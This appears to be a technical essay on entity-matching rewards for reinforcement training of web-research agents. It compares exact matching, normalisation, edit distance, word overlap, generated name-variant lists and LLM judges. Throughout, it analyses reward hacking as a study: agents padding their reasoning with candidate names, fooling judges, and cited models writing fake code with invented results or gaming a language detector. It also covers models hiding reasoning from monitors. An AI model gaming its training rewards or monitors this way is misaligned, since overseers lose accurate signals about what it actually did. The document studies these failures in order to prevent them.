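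Wang and colleagues switched to F1, calculated only on the main points, which solved the problem for a while. Later in training, the model began repeating the same critique, and its responses became extremely long. The reward for critiques rose while the reward for correct judgements fell. Wang and colleagues then told the language model that scored the critiques to check for repetition. Exact entity matching already stops repetition from raising the reward because each name counts only once, but it does not prevent the earlier problem that F1 was meant to solve.

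Developers can design a reward for quantity so that the agent gains nothing from excess. Sathish and colleagues want their agent to propose several different search queries at a time, and it loses part of its reward if some are duplicates or badly formatted. A rollout with no text search loses nothing on this measure, so the agent can't gain by searching when it doesn't need to.

In *GRASP*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a search agent with a reward based partly on word overlap between its answer and the correct one. They capped this part of the reward at 0.25 whenever the agent's output contained more than ten answer tags, to stop it from trying many candidate answers in one rollout. They describe the cap as a safeguard and don't report that their agent had tried this.

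Gandhi and colleagues also use F1 to reward the agent for reading the right documents. Suppose a question has two relevant documents and the agent reads both plus two irrelevant ones. Its recall is 1, but its precision is 0.5, so its F1 score is 0.67. If it had read only the relevant ones, it would have scored 1.

Scoring names with F1 would discourage long lists. In the example with three ground-truth entities, the rollout that listed sixty candidates would score about 0.10, while the one that mentioned only two correct names would score 0.80. But a good researcher also considers possibilities that turn out to be wrong. The successful polar rollout mentions the leader of the expedition, the admiral and several things that aren't on the ground-truth list, and an F1 reward would penalise it for some of them. The agent might then learn to leave alternatives out of its thoughts.

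### Looking for names in search results

Another approach is to reward a model when its searches can find an entity, regardless of what it writes about that entity. *QREF* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reward of this kind to train a separate model, the Query Refiner, which rewrites a deep-research agent's search queries to make them more specific and less repetitive. The agent itself receives no further training.

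For each search step in the training data, Chen and colleagues list the entities the agent needs to find. They run both the agent's original queries and the refiner's new ones, and look for each entity in the short extracts the search engine returns. An entity counts as found if it appears in three of the top ten results (30%) for at least one query.

The reward depends on how the refiner changed the outcome for each entity:

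| Outcome for the entity | Score |
|---|---|
| Only the new queries find it | +1.0 |
| Both sets of queries find it | +0.1 |
| Neither set finds it | −0.2 |
| Only the original queries find it | −0.8 |

The program averages these scores over all the entities for that step. If there are four entities and the refiner gains one, keeps two and loses one, the total is 1.0 + 0.2 − 0.8 = 0.4, so the reward is 0.1. The refiner gets −1 if it produces no usable queries, or if the average is negative and at least half of its queries return nothing.

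Checking the search results for entity names prevents several tricks that exact matching in thoughts allows. The refiner writes a short explanation of its changes, but the program doesn't search it for names, so padding it or filling it with candidates earns no credit. Copying names from the results into the refiner's text doesn't earn credit either. The refiner has to write a query that returns pages mentioning the entity.

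The refiner could still guess by putting a likely name it remembers into a query, since the search results will probably contain that name. Chen and colleagues instruct the refiner not to add outside knowledge or hidden answers, but the reward doesn't penalize this. An entity counts if any query in the batch finds it, so the refiner could also try more candidate names by sending more queries.

Their results don't suggest that the refiner learned to send useless queries. They counted a query as ineffective if a second model, which filters the search results, discarded everything the query returned. On BrowseComp, with Tongyi DeepResearch as the agent, 62% of queries were ineffective when the refiner was trained only by imitation, and 36% were after reinforcement learning with the entity reward. With WebSailor as the agent, the share fell from 71% to 39%.

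The same reward would work less well for the agent itself, because it gives credit for making a name appear in the search results even if the agent never notices it. That matters less for the refiner, whose job ends when the results arrive. A reward for the agent would need to connect the name, the evidence and the agent's conclusion. *STAMP* (2026), for example, counts an entity only if the agent identifies it in its response and cites pages that support it.

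### Effects on the reasoning as a record

People read an agent's thoughts to understand how it reached its answer. A reward based on the words in those thoughts could make them a less reliable record, because training would favour names that earn credit, whether or not they played any part in the agent's decision.

*Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025) warns in its review of earlier work that monitoring a model's intermediate reasoning can lead the model to hide what it is doing or game the monitor. This concern applies to rewards for reasoning in general.

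Entity matching puts the most pressure on the agent's reasoning when questions are hard, because the names in a rollout affect its reward only if its answer is wrong. If the reward distorts the agent's reasoning, it would probably do so first on questions the agent usually gets wrong.

Reasoning isn't necessarily a reliable record without such a reward, either. Ma and colleagues describe agents that learn to call search tools because doing so satisfies the training program, but whose later reasoning and answers stay the same even when the search results change in meaningful ways. Ma and colleagues attribute this to rewards based only on the format and the final answer.

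*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also found that checking outcomes does little to identify faithful explanations. It used decisions for which a program could work out exactly which reasons mattered. Given a faithful and an unfaithful explanation, a checker that looked only at the outcome chose the unfaithful one 50.4% of the time, about the same as chance.

Zhao and colleagues argue that rewarding an agent for carrying important names into its thoughts makes its reasoning more coherent by helping it stay on the subject. In one of their examples of poor reasoning, an agent opens a page about the Teatro Farnese, an Italian theatre, to look for its architectural features. The page contains a useful fact, but the agent ignores it and turns to a different theatre, the Teatro alla Scala, in its next thought. Zhao and colleagues don't discuss whether the reward makes the agent's thoughts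 less reliable.

This is plausible, but they base it on case studies and give no figures. It also addresses a different concern, since an agent's thoughts can stay on topic and still misrepresent what the agent relied on.

A more direct test would be to change a name in the agent's thoughts and see whether its next steps change. Ma and colleagues use a similar idea in training. After each search, their agent must say whether the results were helpful and, if so, which ones it is using. The program then alters the cited evidence, and part of the reward depends on whether the agent's judgement of its helpfulness changes accordingly. Zhao and colleagues report no comparable test, so their results don't show whether an agent trained with E-GRPO relies on the names it writes any more than one trained with ordinary GRPO.

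## What does exact matching miss, and what do the misses cost?

Exact matching misses a name when the agent writes it differently from the recorded version. The miss does little harm if it happens in every rollout in the group. It does more harm when some rollouts use the recorded name and others use a variant, because training then favours one way of writing the name.

### How a correct name goes uncounted

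| Difference | Recorded name | What the agent might write |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling or transliteration | Karl Weyprecht | Carl Weyprecht |
| Abbreviation | Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal | RGS Founder's Medal |
| Synonym or former name | Mumbai | Bombay |
| Word order | Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal | Founder's Medal of the Royal Geographical Society |
| Another language | International Polar Year | Internationales Polarjahr |
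| Apostrophe style | Founder's Medal (straight) | Founder’s Medal (curly) |
| Extra words in the recorded title | Albert Einstein | Einstein |

Several of these differences occur in the polar rollouts. The failed agent wrote "Carl Weyprecht" in its last thought, which did not reduce its reward because Weyprecht was the answer and not on the entity list. The successful agent abbreviated the medal's name and also changed its word order in a tool call.

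Exact matching is particularly likely to miss an entity when the list uses its official title, which may contain words the agent leaves out. The Waypoint Coverage Reward of Wu and colleagues looks for Wikidata titles, and one of their examples is a path from Einstein to Bern. Wikidata's title for the physicist is "Albert Einstein", so an agent that used only his surname would get no credit for him.

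Checking final answers with fixed rules has the same problem. *SearchArt* (2026), which trains a search agent, lists paraphrases, multiple valid names for one entity, and differences in language or format as the usual reasons these rules can't determine whether an answer is correct.

Some of these misses are easy to prevent. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes a common reward for final answers that standardizes both texts, for example by lowercasing them and removing punctuation, and then accepts a match with any answer on a list. This would prevent misses caused by apostrophes and some alternative names. Zhao and colleagues describe no such clean-up for E-GRPO's standard matcher, which has one recorded string for each entity.

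An agent gets several chances to match a name, since one match in any thought is enough. If it used the recorded form half the time, and each choice were independent, four mentions would give it a 94% chance of a match. But the choices aren't independent, because agents have writing habits. An agent that always types straight apostrophes will never match a name recorded with a curly one, however often it mentions the name.

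### Short names inside longer ones

Exact matching can also give false credit when one name contains another. The successful polar agent first wrote "Tegetthoff" in its second thought, as the surname of Admiral Wilhelm von Tegetthoff. The entry on the list refers to the ship, but exact matching doesn't distinguish between the two.

On the path to Bern, an agent that writes "ETH Zurich" gets credit for both the university and the city. On the film question, the listed name "Leonardo" would match a sentence about Leonardo da Vinci. Requiring whole-word matches wouldn't help in any of these cases, because the shorter name is a whole word within the longer one.

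Shortening the names on the list would therefore reduce missed matches but add false ones. "Founder's Medal" would match more of the ways an agent might refer to the Royal Geographical Society's award, but it would also match any other society's medal of that name.

### Are the entities short and definite?

Zhao and colleagues defend exact matching by arguing that their entities are short, definite strings with little ambiguity. "Tegetthoff" fits this description well because it is a single unusual word, and an agent that has found the ship has little choice about what to call it.

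"Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal" does not match. A writer can give the society's name in full or as "RGS". That name can come first with a possessive, first without one, or last after "of the". The apostrophes can be straight or curly. These choices alone produce twelve reasonable names, and the list contains only one of them.

The successful agent referred to the medal four times in its thoughts, but exact matching catches only two of those references. It misses the abbreviation in the last thought and the phrase "the Founder's Medal or a similar distinction from the Royal Geographical Society" in the third, which names both the medal and the society but doesn't contain the recorded string.

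"International Polar Year" is a harder case. The failed agent wrote in a thought that the expedition had contributed to "the idea of international polar scientific collaboration". This describes the initiative but doesn't show that the agent knew its name or knew that it was a specific event. It is reasonable for a strict matcher to reject this description, and anyone designing a looser one would have to decide how much knowledge a description demonstrates.

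Zhao and colleagues accept elsewhere in the paper that exact matching tends to miss alternative spellings, synonyms and abbreviations, and they test lists of variants as a remedy. Their defence holds for some entities, but they don't say how many.

### How often do misses happen?

No one appears to have published a miss rate for entities in a deep-research agent's thoughts. To measure one, people would have to read rollouts and decide which entities the agent had established. The nearest figures come from checks on final answers.

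Wu and colleagues checked their search agents' final answers by exact matching, then used a language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to accept any failed answers that had the same meaning as the reference answer. Their agent based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct averaged 35.8% under exact matching and 49.5% under the combined check, so exact matching missed about 28% of the answers that the combined check accepted. They publish both scores for six agents trained with their method, and this share ranges from 18% to 29% across the six.

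The miss rate also varied by test. For the same Qwen agent, exact matching missed 17% of the answers the judge accepted on PopQA, a set of simple factual questions, and 47% on MuSiQue, whose questions require several steps. If the judge accepted some wrong answers, the true miss rates are lower.

Exact matching could miss entities in thoughts more or less often than it misses final answers. It could miss fewer because an entity only has to appear somewhere in several paragraphs of reasoning, whereas a final answer has to match as a whole, so an extra word can make it fail. It could miss more because E-GRPO's standard matcher accepts one version of a name, while question-answering tests often accept several versions of an answer.

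Rule-based checkers also reject correct answers in mathematics. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) asked two language models to re-mark 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Both models considered 38.5% of the answers correct. Xu and colleagues read 200 of these and disagreed with only one. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, followed by formatting and notation.

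This 38.5% is the share of rejections that were mistaken, which is different from the share of correct answers that were rejected. Suppose a model gives 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones, and a checker rejects all the wrong ones and five of the correct ones. A third of its rejections are mistaken, but it has rejected only 5.6% of the correct answers.

Miss rates of the second kind vary widely. *Checking the Checkers* reports that rule-based checkers miss between 42% and 65% of correct answers on general science questions, compared with 14% or less in mathematics. Even in mathematics, the rate depends on how the checker is configured. In one audit, four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the originals.

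The lowest estimate comes from short mathematical answers. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) scored about 200,000 of them with several sets of rules. Exact string matching accepted 24.7% and the most flexible rules accepted 26.3%, so exact matching missed about 6% of the answers the flexible rules accepted. On a smaller sample with human labels, exact matching was right 75.9% of the time, and a version that first standardised spaces and formatting commands was right 89.5% of the time. That sample was chosen partly to include cases where the rules disagreed, so it exaggerates how often they differ in practice.

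The long medal name is probably closer to the science answers, and "Tegetthoff" is closer to a short number. A single average for a list containing both would hide most of the variation.

### When a miss does harm

Suppose all eight rollouts in a group give wrong answers, but each finds the medal and calls it the "RGS Founder's Medal". Exact matching misses the medal in all eight, but crediting them all would have left their advantages unchanged.

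The miss doesn't cancel if only four rollouts found the medal and all four abbreviated its name, because the reward then treats them like the rollouts that didn't find it. The model doesn't learn anything false from this, but it loses a useful signal about which rollouts found the medal.

The worst case is a group whose rollouts did equal work but wrote a name differently. Suppose all eight fail, and all find the *Tegetthoff* and the medal but not the International Polar Year. Four write the medal's recorded name, so they match two names and earn 0.3. The other four abbreviate it, so they match one and earn 0.15. The advantages are +1 for the first four and −1 for the others, so training encourages half the rollouts and discourages the other half purely because of an abbreviation.

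A correct answer in the group reduces the effect. Suppose one rollout answers correctly and matches both names, four wrong ones match both, and three wrong ones abbreviate the medal's name. The advantage is −0.12 for the wrong rollouts that use the recorded name and −0.69 for those that abbreviate it. Training then discourages both kinds of wrong rollout, but it discourages the abbreviating ones more.

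Experiments with deliberate errors also suggest that errors affecting a whole group are less harmful than errors affecting only some of its members. *Checking the Checkers* describes a study of code-writing models in which reversing the rewards of up to 15% of whole groups kept the best result within 2 points of normal training. Reversing only 10% of individual rewards lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A reversed reward is a more serious error than a missed name, so these figures can't be applied directly to entity matching.

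Whether misses tend to cluster within a group of rollouts depends on how the answers differ from the reference. Xin measured how much checking errors cluster within groups of eight answers to the same mathematics question, on a scale where 0 means the errors are independent and 1 means the checker is either right or wrong about the whole group. Overall, clustering was 0.53. It was about 0.66 for intervals and lists of coordinates, but only 0.09 for stray spaces at the end of an answer and about 0 for units written as text. Some of the clustering may reflect how hard each question was, which Xin did not separate out.

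Entity names may follow a similar pattern. An agent probably uses the same apostrophe style in every rollout, so those misses would mostly cancel. But the agent switched between "RGS" and the full name even within a single thought, so rollouts in the same group could easily use different names. This is a guess from the polar example, because nobody has measured clustering for names.

### Teaching the agent to spell

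When exact matching accepts some correct answers in a group and rejects others, training makes the recorded form more common. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) found that models can adapt readily to this kind of error. They trained small models on arithmetic with checkers designed to make consistent mistakes. One checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark. The models learned to avoid the mark, then improved at arithmetic, and ended up about as accurate as models trained with a perfect checker.

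A more extreme version rejected every correct answer written in English. At first it rejected nearly everything, but a model from Alibaba's Qwen family learned to answer in Chinese and then improved as usual. OLMo3-7B instead got around the rule by filling its responses with repeated English words, which caused the language-detection program to misclassify them.

A deep-research agent might similarly learn to write names in full and copy them from its sources instead of paraphrasing them. That habit would be fairly harmless and could even make the agent's reasoning easier to follow, but teaching it would use up some of the training signal.

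But the agent can learn only what is predictable. The formatting rule was the same for every arithmetic question, whereas each research question has its own names and the agent never sees the list. Copying the title of a Wikipedia page might often work, but the page that the agent opened to check the medal in the failed polar example was titled "Gold Medal (RGS)". If no rollout produces the recorded wording, the agent can't learn it. Egashira and colleagues similarly point out that a checker that rejects every answer in a subject gives the model no useful signal there.

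### A simple error model

Two numbers can describe a matcher's errors. The miss rate, n, is the probability that it fails to count an entity that the agent found. The false-credit rate, f, is the probability that it counts an entity that the agent did not find. If the agent found a share s of the entities, the matcher counts (1 − n) of that share and f of the rest:

expected match rate = (1 − n) × s + f × (1 − s) = f + (1 − n − f) × s

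The slope, 1 − n − f, is how much the match rate rises as the agent finds more entities. A perfect matcher has a slope of 1. At 0, the match rate is unrelated to what the agent found, and below 0, it falls as the agent finds more. *Checking the Checkers* gives the same formula for checkers of final answers, where the slope is known as Youden's index, or J.

GRPO removes f when it subtracts the group's average. When every answer in the group is wrong, dividing by the standard deviation also cancels the slope, just as it cancels alpha. If every match rate equaled its expected value, these errors would have no effect in such a group.

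Matching errors add noise to the reward. A list may have only three or four entities, and the matcher either counts each one or doesn't, so a single error can change which rollout scores highest. The table below compares two rollouts on a question with four entities, one that found three and one that found two. The error rates are illustrative, not measured, and the calculation assumes independent errors.

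| Matcher | n | f | Slope | Better rollout scores higher | Tie | Better rollout scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.78 | 64% | 28% | 8% |
| LLM judge | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.87 | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| LLM judge after the agent learns to fool it | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 49% | 36% | 15% |

Some examples in *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), which compares checkers for mathematics, fit the assumption that a judge misses fewer correct answers than a strict checker but accepts more wrong ones. A strict program rejected a correct list of four number pairs because the model had put each pair in its own box. OpenAI's o3, as the judge, accepted that list but also gave credit for an incomplete set of solutions.

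With these starting rates, the judge is clearly the better matcher because it ranks the two rollouts correctly more often and rarely reverses them. Exact matching becomes better only if training raises the judge's false-credit rate far enough. If n stays at 0.03, the two slopes are equal when f reaches 0.19.

### Why errors that the agent can cause are worse

The last row of the table assumes that both rollouts fool the judge equally well, but while the agent is still learning to do this, only some of its rollouts will. Suppose two rollouts each find two of the four entities, and one also pads its thoughts, which raises f from 0.10 to 0.50. Its expected match rate rises by 0.20, from 0.535 to 0.735. Finding a third entity instead of padding would have added about 0.22, so padding raises the match rate almost as much as real progress does, and is probably much easier to learn.

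An error that affects every rollout equally makes progress harder to measure but gives the agent no reason to change its behaviour. An error that the agent can cause becomes more common each time training rewards the behaviour that causes it. Exact matching has this problem too, since an agent could raise the false-credit rate by copying every name from its search results.

Misses also depend on how the agent writes, but avoiding them is much less dangerous than earning false credit. An agent that has found an entity can avoid a miss just by writing the entity's recorded name, whereas it earns false credit by doing something other than finding the entity.

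### Experiments with noisy rewards

Research on imperfect rewards broadly supports this distinction. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studies random errors, which the model can neither cause nor avoid. It predicts that training improves a model whenever J is above 0, has no consistent effect at 0 and makes the model worse below 0. Above 0, more noise slows learning but doesn't change the end result. In its experiments on Python programming, learning went in the predicted direction.

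In those experiments, false credit lowered the model's score more than misses did. *Checking the Checkers* reports that with J at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were misses and 14.6 when most were false credit, compared with 20.8 without errors. On this evidence, a matcher that errs by missing names is better than one with the same J that errs by giving false credit.

Random errors can also do lasting damage in some set-ups. Developers often add a penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version, and with that penalty, longer training may not make up for the errors. Wu and colleagues include the penalty, but Zhao and colleagues do not. The damage also depends on the model. In one study in the survey, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards reversed for 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without errors, whereas Llama-3.1-8B collapsed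 when 30% were reversed.

Natural misses have had smaller effects. Xu and colleagues found that early in training, their rule-based checker marked every answer wrong in 50% of groups, though only 35% had no correct answer. The misses therefore wasted many groups that could have provided a training signal. According to *Checking the Checkers*, correcting the misses raised the average score from 51.8 to 54.5.

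In the closest result for search agents, exact matching made little difference to the score. *SOAR* (2026) rewards an agent partly for consistency with its sources, which it normally checks by exact matching. Repeating the training with Claude Opus 4.8 as the checker raised the average score from 0.4160 to 0.4187, a gain small enough to be due to chance. *SOAR* kept exact matching because it was faster and cheaper. This is only indirect evidence about E-GRPO, which searches the agent's thoughts for a list of names.

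False credit has had much larger effects when the model could trigger it. In other runs, Egashira and colleagues made their arithmetic checker accept any response containing a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to begin its responses with it and stopped improving at about 64% accuracy, compared with 85.6% under a perfect checker. When the word was "python", the model learned to write imitation computer code with invented results, and its accuracy ended at 0.6%.

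The difference came from the behaviour that accompanied each word. "Certainly" could precede a correct calculation, whereas the imitation code replaced the calculation. Egashira and colleagues found the same pattern with other short phrases. Training levelled off too early when they rewarded a common phrase that usually appeared in better-than-average responses, and it could collapse when the phrase usually appeared in worse ones.

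Mentioning many names is probably more like "Certainly" than "python", because an agent can list names and still do good research. If so, gaming an entity-matching reward would more likely stall the agent's progress than destroy its abilities. No experiment has tested this directly.

Error rates measured before training don't predict the outcome either. Egashira and colleagues made one checker accept answers that were slightly too high or too low, and another accept errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models, because it pushed them consistently in that direction. So the judge may not train a better agent than exact matching, despite its initial slope of 0.87 in the table.

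The faulty checkers in these experiments supplied the whole reward, whereas matching errors in E-GRPO affect only the partial credit for wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on every tenth step was enough to prevent most of the harm in the runs that had levelled off, but preventing collapse took a perfect checker on every second step. E-GRPO gets accurate feedback from any group that contains a correct answer, as long as the answer itself is marked correctly. When every answer is wrong, the match rate is the only signal, and nothing in the group corrects its errors.

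## How do fuzzy matching, lists of name variants and LLM judges compare?

A list of name variants that a language model writes before training is the most promising replacement for exact matching. It accepts common alternatives to a name, and the agent's output can't change it. Matchers that measure similar spelling or shared words often score a wrong name above a right one. An LLM judge can recognise almost any wording, but it takes far more compute to run, and an agent can learn to fool it unless the judge also checks the evidence.

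### Text normalisation

Normalisation converts both the recorded name and the agent's text to a standard form before an exact search. A typical program lowercases letters, straightens apostrophes, collapses repeated spaces and removes accents. It splits a letter such as "é" into a plain "e" and a separate accent mark, then deletes the mark. Chen and colleagues use a normalised match to look for entities in search results.

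This removes all mismatches between straight and curly apostrophes. It also accepts "Sao Paulo" for "São Paulo" and "international polar year" for "International Polar Year". It does not handle abbreviations, synonyms or changes in word order, and it misses some spelling conventions. Removing the accent from "Müller" gives "Muller", but many people write "Mueller". The Polish letter "ł" has no separate mark to delete, so "Łódź" becomes "Łodz" instead of "Lodz" unless the programmer adds a special rule.

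The false credit comes mostly from short names. In lower case, the abbreviations "WHO" and "US" become "who" and "us", which appear in almost any English text. The matcher should keep the capitals in abbreviations and accept only whole words. With neither precaution, "RGS" would match part of "icebergs", a word likely to appear in answers about polar exploration.

For names of ordinary length, normalisation adds very little false credit and takes almost no computation, so developers have little reason to leave it out, whichever other matcher they choose.

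### Edit distance

Edit distance is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into another. To turn "Peking" into "Beijing", change the P to B, change the k to i and insert a j, for a total of three edits. A program usually converts this into a similarity score so that it can compare names of different lengths:

similarity = 1 − (edits ÷ length of the longer name)

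"Beijing" has seven letters, so the similarity is 1 − 3/7, or 0.57. The matcher accepts any pair that scores above a chosen threshold.

Two unrelated names can be closer in spelling than two names for the same thing. "Austria" becomes "Australia" with only two insertions, which gives a similarity of 0.78. Any threshold low enough to accept Peking for Beijing will also accept Australia for Austria. Longer names have the same problem:

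| Recorded name | Text | Same thing? | Edits | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Peking | Yes | 3 | 0.57 |
| Austria | Australia | No | 2 | 0.78 |
| Karl Weyprecht | Carl Weyprecht | Yes | 1 | 0.93 |
| 2014 World Series | 2012 World Series | No | 1 | 0.94 |
| Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal | RGS Founder's Medal | Yes | 25 | 0.43 |
| Royal Geographical Society's Founder's Medal | Royal Geographical Society's Patron's Medal | No | 7 | 0.84 |

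Both medal names in the "Text" column come from the polar rollouts. With a threshold of 0.8, the matcher would reject the right medal and accept the wrong one.

Edit distance is better suited to typing errors and small differences in transliteration, such as Karl and Carl. A threshold of 0.9 accepts that pair and rejects both Australia and the Patron's Medal. It still treats the two World Series as a match, so a developer would need a separate rule requiring numbers to match exactly.

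A single threshold also allows more edits in long names than in short ones. At 0.8, a 44-character name can differ by eight edits, enough to replace a whole word, but a four-letter name cannot differ at all. Lowering the threshold to 0.75 would allow one edit in a four-letter name, so "Bern" in lower case would match "been".

The program has to compare each name with every stretch of text of about the same length. For a 44-character name and 10,000 characters of thoughts, that takes about 440,000 small steps, or only a few milliseconds on an ordinary computer, but each extra stretch is another chance for an accidental match.

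An agent would find it hard to exploit edit distance with filler, because the filler would have to nearly spell a name the agent doesn't know. Copying every name from the search results is a greater danger, because the copied names would include both the listed names and others spelled like them.

Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explore-on-Graph*, tested a similar idea on whole chains of facts. They trained models to answer questions from a knowledge graph, which stores each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. For example, the relation "sports.sports_team.championships" connects "San Francisco Giants" to "2014 World Series". Their standard reward counts a fact only if all three parts appear as exact strings in the model's reasoning. Nobody would write that relation in ordinary prose, but the model can copy it from the graph in its prompt. An agent searching the web has no such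 labels to copy.

Yan and colleagues also tried a looser reward based on graph edit distance, which counts the points and links you would have to add, remove or replace to turn one graph into another. On CWQ, a test of multi-step questions, the best version of this reward gave an F1 score of 69.7. The strict reward gave 73.9 with a Llama model and 69.8 with Qwen2.5-7B. They suggest that the looser reward let the model gain credit by adding or swapping items without following the right path. However, they don't say which of the two models they used for the looser reward, so the real difference on this test could be close to zero.

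### Word overlap

Another way to loosen a matcher is to count how many of a name's words appear in the text, in any order. This accepts "Founder's Medal of the Royal Geographical Society" if the program ignores possessive endings. Counting words doesn't help much with abbreviations. "RGS Founder's Medal" contains two of the five words in the recorded name, while the full name of the Patron's Medal contains four, so the wrong medal again scores higher.

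Kansal and Jha (2026), in *Knowledge Graphs are Implicit Reward Models*, use word overlap to reward medical reasoning. Their models answer multiple-choice questions from memory, without searching. Each question comes from a path through a medical knowledge graph, which might run from a disease to a drug and then to a condition in which the drug is unsafe. The reward depends on how much of the path's vocabulary appears in the model's reasoning:

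coverage = path words found in the reasoning ÷ all words on the path

path reward = (1.2 × coverage + bonus) × repetition factor, up to a maximum of 1.5

The bonus is 0.3 if at least two path words appear and 0 otherwise. The repetition factor lowers the reward when the model repeats itself. Strictly, the formula counts tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words.

Such a loose matcher needs these guards because individual words are much easier to match than full names. The three ground-truth entities in the polar question contain nine words, and three of them, "international", "polar" and "geographical", are in the question itself. An agent that only restates the question, as the failed agent did in its first thought, would have a coverage of one third. This formula would give it 1.2 × 1/3 + 0.3 = 0.7, almost half the maximum, before it ran any searches, while exact matching would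 give it nothing.

By the end of its rollout, the failed agent had used all nine words, which would earn the full 1.5 if it avoided the repetition penalty. That includes full credit for the International Polar Year because the agent used "year" while looking up the date of a medal, though it never mentioned the Polar Year itself.

The two-word minimum doesn't prevent this. Kansal and Jha describe it as a requirement to match at least two distinct entities, which should discourage trivial matches and encourage the model to connect facts. But their formula only adds a bonus for meeting the minimum, so a single match still earns some reward. If the tokens are single words, two words from the same name also earn the bonus.

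Kansal and Jha included the repetition penalty to stop the model's language from degenerating during training. Repeating a word wouldn't raise coverage anyway, because coverage counts each word once. The penalty wouldn't catch a long list of different medical terms, although the limit of 1,792 tokens per response restricts the list's length. The maximum of 1.5 has no effect with these settings, because full coverage plus the bonus comes to exactly 1.5.

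Word overlap can also outweigh correctness in the total reward. A correct answer adds 0.1 and a wrong one subtracts 1, yet a wrong answer with full coverage scores 0.5, while a correct answer with no coverage scores only 0.1. In E-GRPO, a wrong answer can never score above a correct one in the right format. Kansal and Jha compare only two attempts per question, so GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives the higher-scoring attempt +1 and the other −1, however small the difference. When both answers are wrong, one extra matching word can decide which one training encourages.

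Even so, the reward helped in their best set-up. After imitation training, their 8-billion-parameter model answered 70.9% of 3,675 test questions correctly. Reinforcement learning with only the answer reward raised this to 79.5%, and adding path coverage raised it to 82.2%. But when they combined path coverage with an answer reward that didn't penalise wrong answers, accuracy fell to 68.0%, lower than after imitation training alone. When they skipped imitation training, path coverage did worse than the answer reward alone with all three amounts of training data.

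Kansal and Jha also tried rewarding overlap with a complete explanation written by Gemini 2.5 Pro. They measured it with Jaccard similarity, the number of different words two texts share divided by the number of different words across the two. This reward too did worse than the answer reward alone at all three sizes, and they say it encouraged the model to imitate the explanation's style. These results come from single-choice medical questions, but they suggest that the usefulness of a word-overlap reward depends heavily on what a developer combines it with.

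### Robust Matching

Zhao and colleagues tested a remedy they call Robust Matching. Before training, they prompt a language model to write 5 to 10 variants of each ground-truth entity, including synonyms and paraphrases, abbreviations, spelling variations (such as regional differences and common typing errors), and formal and informal ways of referring to the entity. During training, a program searches the agent's thoughts for these strings and counts an entity if it finds any of its variants.

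Unlike edit distance, a list of name variants can match two names that look nothing alike, such as Mumbai and Bombay, without accepting every name with similar spelling. The list covers only the variants that the model generated, so it works best alongside normalisation. Normalising apostrophes would cut the twelve reasonable names for the Founder's Medal to six, few enough to fit on the list.

Zhao and colleagues compared how the two matchers scored correct and wrong rollouts. With Robust Matching, many more of the correct rollouts had a normalised match rate of 1, meaning they matched as many entities as any rollout in their group. Fewer of the wrong rollouts scored 0, and their scores were more spread out. They conclude that Robust Matching captures near-misses better and is a more accurate sign of correct reasoning.

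They present this as a pair of graphs and don't give a correlation for either matcher. A matcher that gave more false credit would also produce fewer scores of 0 among wrong rollouts, since any extra match can lift a rollout above 0. To tell whether this happened, someone would have to read a sample of the new matches and check whether the agent had established those entities.

They then trained their 30-billion-parameter agent with Robust Matching and kept everything else the same. The scores are the percentage of correct answers on four tests of web research:

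| Test | Exact matching | Robust Matching | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 48.5 | 49.2 | +0.7 |
| BrowseComp | 12.9 | 12.9 | 0 |
| BrowseComp-ZH (Chinese) | 26.4 | 26.8 | +0.4 |
| xbench-DeepSearch | 46.7 | 47.0 | +0.3 |

### Are these gains distinguishable from noise?

Each score is an average over three attempts per question. The version of GAIA in this experiment has 103 questions, so a gain of 0.7 points means two more correct answers in 309 attempts. On xbench-DeepSearch, which has 100 questions, the gain is one more correct answer in 300 attempts. On BrowseComp-ZH, which has 289 questions, it is three more in 867.

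If the attempts were independent, two equally good agents would typically differ by about 4 points on GAIA by chance. Using the same questions for both agents may reduce this difference, but a 0.7-point gap would still be very weak evidence that one agent is better.

Scores also vary between training runs. Yan and colleagues trained three times with different random seeds, and the standard deviation of their scores was between about 0.2 and 0.5 points, depending on the model and the test. Retraining with the same matcher could therefore produce gaps like these. Zhao and colleagues report only one run with Robust Matching.

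They were more cautious about a similar result elsewhere in the paper. When they gradually reduced alpha, the weight of the partial credit, to 0 during training, the scores changed by between −0.3 and +0.6 points. They concluded that reducing alpha had no clear or consistent advantage. The same conclusion fits the Robust Matching results, although they call those promising.

The experiment provides some evidence that the looser matcher did no obvious harm. The agent's scores didn't fall, as they probably would have if it had learned to exploit vague variants on a large scale. But, as with exact matching, the run may have been too short for such a habit to develop.

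### Why a fixed list is harder to fool

A live judge reads whatever the agent writes, so the agent can learn wording that misleads it. With Robust Matching, the language model generates the name variants before the agent writes anything, so the agent's filler can't add to the list. The agent earns credit only by writing one of about ten specific strings. A developer can also read the list before training and delete bad entries, but can't check a judge's decisions ahead of time.

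The list can still contain mistakes. The prompt gives the language model the entity's name but not the question it came from. Given only "Georgia", the model might suggest "Peach State" when the question is about the country, or "Sakartvelo", the country's name in Georgian, when it is about the US state. Asking for informal names can also produce short, vague ones such as "gold medal", which would match almost any discussion of honours.

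As with missed names, the error does the most harm when it affects only some rollouts in a group. If many lists contained general terms such as "gold medal" or "the expedition", an agent could also learn to use more of them on every question, and the reward would again favor filler.

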